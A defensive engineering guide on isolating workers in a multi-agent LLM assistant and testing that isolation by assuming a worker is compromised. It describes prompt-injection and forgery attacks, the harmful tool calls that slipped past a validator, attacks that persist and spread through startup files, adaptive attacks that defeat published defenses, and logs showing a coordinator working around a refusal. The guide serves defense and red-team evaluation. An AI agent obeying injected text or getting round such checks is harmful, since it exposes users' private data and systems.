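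Teams use considerably more tokens than a single session. For sequential work, edits to the same file, or work with many dependencies, Anthropic recommends a single session or ordinary subagents instead. In its guide to running agents in parallel, Anthropic asks developers to consider whether the workers need to talk to each other when choosing among the options.

Measurements give only modest support for direct communication. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the mesh beat the star by about three percentage points on web research and four on office work, but lost by two on financial analysis. Yan calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction". He prefers a manager that divides up the work and combines the results, though he lists getting one worker's discovery to the others as an unsolved problem.

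Teams also weaken the controls that a star depends on. Teammates can share a task list, and any of them can pick up an unassigned task from it. Anthropic says that in sessions with this list, teammates running inside the main terminal can add and edit tasks even if the developer's role definition forbids it. A compromised teammate could therefore plant an instruction as a task without sending anyone a message. Teammates can also submit a plan before they begin, but the software approves it automatically without the lead agent reviewing it.

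Some information can reach other workers without a direct link. Suppose the inbox reader finds that the supplier has withdrawn its quote while the web reader is still looking up prices. The inbox reader's form could include a yes-or-no field for this, and ordinary code could stop the web reader when the answer is yes, without sending it any text. This works only for discoveries the designer foresaw, which excludes most of what agents would tell each other while debugging.

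### Choosing a layout for a job

| What the job is like | Layout | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The parts need little from each other, and some read strangers' text while others hold private data or can act | Isolated workers | Comparing a supplier's quote with published prices |
| Each step depends closely on the last, and the job doesn't need a dangerous combination of powers | One agent | Planning deliveries from the firm's own order book |
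| Agents have to question each other's findings or adjust to each other's changes as they work | Workers that talk | Finding out why the firm's website sometimes loses orders |

The firm should first check whether a single agent needs to read strangers' text, hold private data and act outside the system at the same time. If not, isolation adds little security, and one agent is usually cheaper and easier to test. Splitting the job can still make the work faster or more thorough if the parts are independent.

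If one agent would need all three, the next step is to try writing down what each worker has to receive and return. A form with only a few fields, as in the quote comparison, suggests that the job can be divided. If the form keeps growing, or workers constantly need to know what the others have found, the job probably doesn't divide well.

Fixing a bug reported by a stranger is a difficult case because it needs both a lot of context and dangerous powers. One agent could do the work in a sandbox that holds no secrets and has no network access, and an employee could review the change before the firm uses it. The firm would then remove powers from the agent instead of dividing them among several agents.

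When estimating reach, the designer should count workers that talk to each other as a single agent. None of these workers should have a power that would be dangerous for another of them to have.

A group like this can still serve as one worker in a larger star. To find the cause of the lost orders, the firm could put three debugging agents in one sandbox with a copy of the website's code and a set of invented orders. The agents could message each other freely. The sandbox would have no customer data and no connection to the live website. The only thing to leave it would be a proposed code change, which an employee would review.

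## Testing whether the isolation holds

Once the firm has built its assistant, it can test the isolation by assuming that an attacker already controls one of the workers. A tester replaces that worker with a script that tries to do as much harm as possible, and the tester records everything the script achieves. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, calls this assume-compromise evaluation.

Planting an attack on a web page is a weaker test, because it tests the barriers only if the worker's model obeys the attack. Fokou first sent harmful requests to three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three refused every request, with or without the defenses, so the results could not show whether the defenses worked. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test.

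### Replacing a worker with a script

For the firm's web reader, the test could go as follows:

1. The tester makes a copy of the system with invented data and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them. Each store of private data gets a marked record, such as a customer with a unique name.
2. A script takes the web reader's place in its sandbox, with the same credentials, tools and network rules but no language model.
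3. The script calls every tool in the system, including those the web reader should not have. It also tries every file, address and credential it can find.
4. The script sends the coordinator every reply that the form allows and a selection that it does not. The real coordinator and the other workers respond.
5. The tester records every tool call, message and change to the data, and searches the whole system for the marked records.
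6. The tester repeats the requests with an honest web reader.

The last step separates the attack's effects from ordinary work, because the mail sender may send a message that the employee asked for. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) makes the same comparison, counting only the privileges that an injected run gains beyond a normal run of the same task.

Step 3 mostly tests ordinary code, which should give the same result each time, so the tester needs to try every route, but only once. Step 4 involves a language model, so it needs repeated runs. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports that two measurements of the same case disagreed 13% of the time.

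The tester then does the same for the other workers. The last stand-in replaces the coordinator. It orders every kind of task with forbidden values in the fields, tries to start workers not on the approved list, and puts a link in its answer to the employee. This shows what the software would let a fully compromised coordinator do, regardless of how well the real one behaved in step 4.

A tester can also keep the model and give it hostile instructions, as *TAMAS* (2025) does. This produces more natural replies than a script, but the model may refuse to follow the instructions. *TAMAS* includes an agent that returns contradictory or nonsensical output. This test is worth trying on the firm's system because error handling is a common weak point.

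### Comparing the results with the predicted reach

The tester compares the recorded powers with the list the designer made by following the arrows between agents. With the restrictions described so far, the firm might expect the following.

| Stand-in for | What it should be able to do | A result that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Fetch permitted pages, report false prices | The coordinator receives a sentence |
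| Inbox reader | Read the messages its task allows, write a false summary for the employee | The summary's text enters the coordinator's context |
| Records worker | Read one supplier's purchases, report false figures | It opens the customer list or changes a record |
| Mail sender | Alter a planned message, or falsely report that it was sent | It sends mail to an address that nobody approved |
| Coordinator | Order permitted tasks, give the employee a false answer | A worker carries out an order that the rules forbid |

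If a stand-in achieves more than the designer predicted, the graph is missing an arrow or a barrier has failed. The designer should correct the graph and repeat the test, because the new path may lead further.

A stand-in may also achieve less than predicted. The designer can remove a power from the list if code blocked it, but not if a model declined to use it, because the coordinator might refuse a hostile reply in twenty runs and accept it in the next.

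### What the Parallax test covers

Fokou's system, OpenParallax, separates the agent that proposes actions from the program that carries them out. A validator called Shield checks each proposed action before it reaches the program. Shield applies fixed rules first, then pattern rules and a small trained classifier, then a separate language model, and in rare cases it refers the action to a person.

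In the April 2026 paper, Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls to Shield without running the agent's model. With the default settings, Shield blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%). The three calls that got through with the default settings deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and listed the computer's environment variables, which can include passwords. Shield's language model had classified all three as acceptable.

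The result is good evidence that a check outside the model can stop many harmful actions after an attacker has taken over the model, but it does not show how Shield would handle new attacks. Fokou, an independent researcher, wrote the paper alone and built both the system and the test set. After early tests revealed gaps, he added 17 patterns for dangerous commands, as well as rules for files the validator had missed, then reported results on the same test set. He has released the code and tests, so others can try different attacks.

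The paper also makes the broader claim that a compromise of one agent cannot spread to the others. In OpenParallax, child agents run in separate sandboxes, cannot message each other and return only a result to the main agent. But the test ran no agents, so none could mislead another. Its 25 "multi-agent" cases were also tool calls sent to Shield. A compromised child could still return a false result or an instruction, and the main agent might propose a harmful action because of it. Shield would then have to detect the harm without access to the user's request.

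OpenParallax includes a check that the firm could copy. Each time the agent starts, it tries to write a file outside its sandbox, read a file on the host computer, connect to a forbidden address and reach the program that runs the tools. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. The check would catch a setting that someone changed after the last full test.

### What to measure together

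| Measurement | How the firm could count it |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Runs in which the stand-in achieved its stated goal, such as getting the customer list out |
| Normal tasks | Honest requests completed correctly, both with and without an attack under way |
| Crossings | Runs in which the stand-in's text, data or false claim affected another agent |
| Time to detection | Time from the stand-in's first hostile act until the software stops it or alerts someone |

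Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, show why a test should measure how many unsafe actions are carried out as well as how many agents are compromised. They built a chain of four agents in which one, the validator, reviewed each action before another carried it out. In one test, they replaced the validator with a script that approved everything. All the unsafe actions went through when the system had no other checks, and none did when ordinary code checked each action against a policy. The validator was fully compromised in both cases, so they would have missed this difference if they had counted only compromised agents.

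The second attack planted a fake approval in a document. It never caused an unsafe action, even without the policy check, but it did cause the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the firm's work would have succeeded. Removing fake approvals before the validator read the document raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.9% to 92.6%.

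Systems with similar attack success rates can differ greatly in how often data leaks between their agents. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its defense, which passes references between agents instead of content, with another defense, DRIFT. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases against SecureClaw and 15 of 629 against DRIFT. On a different benchmark that also counted leaks between agents, SecureClaw leaked data in 16 of 496 cases and DRIFT in 358.

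An attack can also remain in the system after its final action is blocked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests on OpenClaw in which an attack wrote itself into an agent's startup file and spread to other agents. A filter could block the harmful command without stopping the attack from persisting or spreading, which left the agent an "asymptomatic carrier" that could do harm later if someone gave it more permissions. The firm's tester should therefore restart the system after each attack and search again for the marked text.

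#### When the false claim is the attack

A crossing can involve false information without any instruction. Wang and Mannby planted forgeries in a folder of fictional records and asked Claude Code questions about the folder. A careful reader could detect the forgeries because they were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference number. In some runs, Wang and Mannby removed the coordinator's file tools so that it could only delegate, as in the strict form of this pattern. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180.

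| Who read the records | One forged note | Five forged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model | 22 | 136 |
| A Haiku 4.5 worker, reporting to Opus 5 | 20 | 75 |
| An Opus 5 worker, reporting to Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, and neither did delegating when the folder contained no forgeries. The errors came from the weaker reader, whose summaries often left out the signs of forgery. The firm would miss this weakness if it tested only the coordinator's model. Delegation also made little difference when the researchers removed those signs, because Opus 5 then accepted the forgery in 175 of 180 cases even when it read the records itself.

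In a simulated version, a worker that had accepted a false claim reported its conclusion to a second model that was not given the source. The second model repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. Giving it the original record prevented every error, but the firm's coordinator would have to read strangers' text to do the same. A stronger model for the web reader would help, and a warning might too. In a small test with a real coding agent, adding a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40.

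#### Time to detection

An alarm after ten minutes is too late to stop an attack that sends out the customer list in two seconds, but it may give the firm time to correct a false account number before the next payment. The firm should therefore compare the detection time with how long each kind of harm takes to become irreversible. It should also count the hostile actions before the alarm, because a slow test system could make detection look faster than it is.

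### How to read a zero

The OpenClaw experiment by Cheng and Tsao had no successful attacks in 649 attempts against the full defense. Suppose each attempt really had a chance *p* of succeeding. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 649 attempts, this gives about 0.46%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

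| Attempts with no successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 649 | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Some papers use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher limit. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 scenarios and an upper limit of 1.58%, compared with 1.24% from the formula above.

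At a success rate of 0.46%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that 50 attempts have less than a 5% chance of even one success, the firm needs about 2,900 test attempts without a success.

The formula also requires independent attempts, and few test sets provide them. Many of the 649 texts probably use the same few ideas. Safin and colleagues ran their 24 unsafe tasks three times each, but repeating a task is not the same as testing a new one. If the three runs of each task always agree, the upper limit is about 12%, rather than the 4.1% that 72 independent runs would give. *PACE* (2026) accounts for this by grouping all attacks on the same task when it estimates uncertainty. It also reports technical failures separately, so that attacks that never ran because of a timeout are not counted as blocked by the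 defense.

When ordinary code makes the decision, the firm can sometimes test every case instead of a sample. It can try all 13 consistent replies from the web reader against the format check and test every tool a worker should not have. The tester may still have missed a route, and no number of repeated runs can rule that out.

Even with independent attempts, the 0.46% limit applies only to attacks of the kind tested, not to attacks designed to get past this defense.

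### Attackers who know the defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defenses using automated search, models trained to attack, and a competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defenses, they succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one defense, while attacks adapted to that defense succeeded 96% of the time.

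On a selected set of cases, human attackers together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers how the defense works. They also warn against relying on a language model to judge the results, since an attack can mislead the judge too. The firm can instead check what reached the mail server and the database.

These defenses used prompts, extra training, filters or hidden test signals. None separated agents or removed their tools, so the results do not show that isolation would fail in the same way. But the firm's coordinator still decides what to order, and a test with fixed attacks could overstate how well it resists attack.

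Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that most evidence for defenses enforced outside the model also comes from fixed attacks. They tested one such defense, Progent, which checks tool calls against rules in code. It lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote specifically for it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one style of attack, and consider the result too limited to settle the question.

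*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets, learning from each response. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary code that inspected each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. That check had to recognize known secrets, which is easier than recognizing a wrong instruction from a coordinator.

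Newer models resist older attacks well, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable automated attackers still succeed against them. The firm should therefore repeat its tests when better attack tools appear, even if its system has not changed.

In the firm's own adaptive test, the testers should have the design documents and see how the coordinator responds to each attempt. They should concentrate on the places where a model still reads free text or chooses among permitted orders. *Cortex* (2026) counts a sequence of revised attempts as one trial, so a hundred revisions of one attack do not justify the upper limit for a hundred independent attempts. A search may also fail only because it was weak. When an automated attack method made no progress against most of the systems tested, *RAISED* (2026) left those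 runs out of its evidence for the defense.

### Review checklist

- The list of agents, tools and credentials matches what is actually running.
- A script has replaced each worker and the coordinator, and the designer has explained every difference from the predicted reach.
- No worker can contact another through files, memory, shared accounts or the firm's own mail and website.
- Ordinary code rejects replies and orders that break the rules, and the tester has seen it do so.
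- Someone who knew the design has tried to defeat it.
- The report gives the number of attempts, the upper limit for every zero, and the results on normal tasks.
- After each attack, the tester restarted the system and looked for anything left behind.
- The firm will repeat the tests after any change to a model, tool, permission or reply form.

### Signs of failure in the logs

To investigate an attack, the firm needs a log that links each user request to the tasks, replies and tool calls that followed. Agents should not be able to change this log. OpenParallax, for example, keeps its log out of the agent's reach and chains the entries with cryptographic codes, so later changes are detectable.

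| What the log shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A worker's reply, followed by an order that the user's request does not explain | The coordinator followed an instruction in the reply |
| A recipient or web address that first appeared in a worker's reply | An attacker chose where data would go |
| A worker refuses a task, and the coordinator gives it to another worker | The coordinator is working around a refusal |
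| Repeated calls to missing tools or blocked addresses | An attacker is exploring what the worker can reach |
| A marked record in the context of a worker that should not have it | Data crossed through the coordinator or a shared resource |
| A worker that is not on the approved list, or that runs after its task has ended | The software is not enforcing the limits on workers |
| A sudden rise in rejected replies or unfinished tasks | An attack is failing but disrupting normal work |

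Any of these can have an innocent cause. For instance, a coordinator may retry a task because a website was down. To find where a problem began, the reviewer can work backwards from the first unexplained action. *PropGuard* (2026) examines each agent's response, incoming messages, memory and tool outputs to decide whether the problem started with that agent, with a message from another agent or with something a tool returned.

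The log will also contain the attacker's text. If the firm uses a language model to search it, that model should have no tools, and an employee should check its conclusions against the recorded actions.
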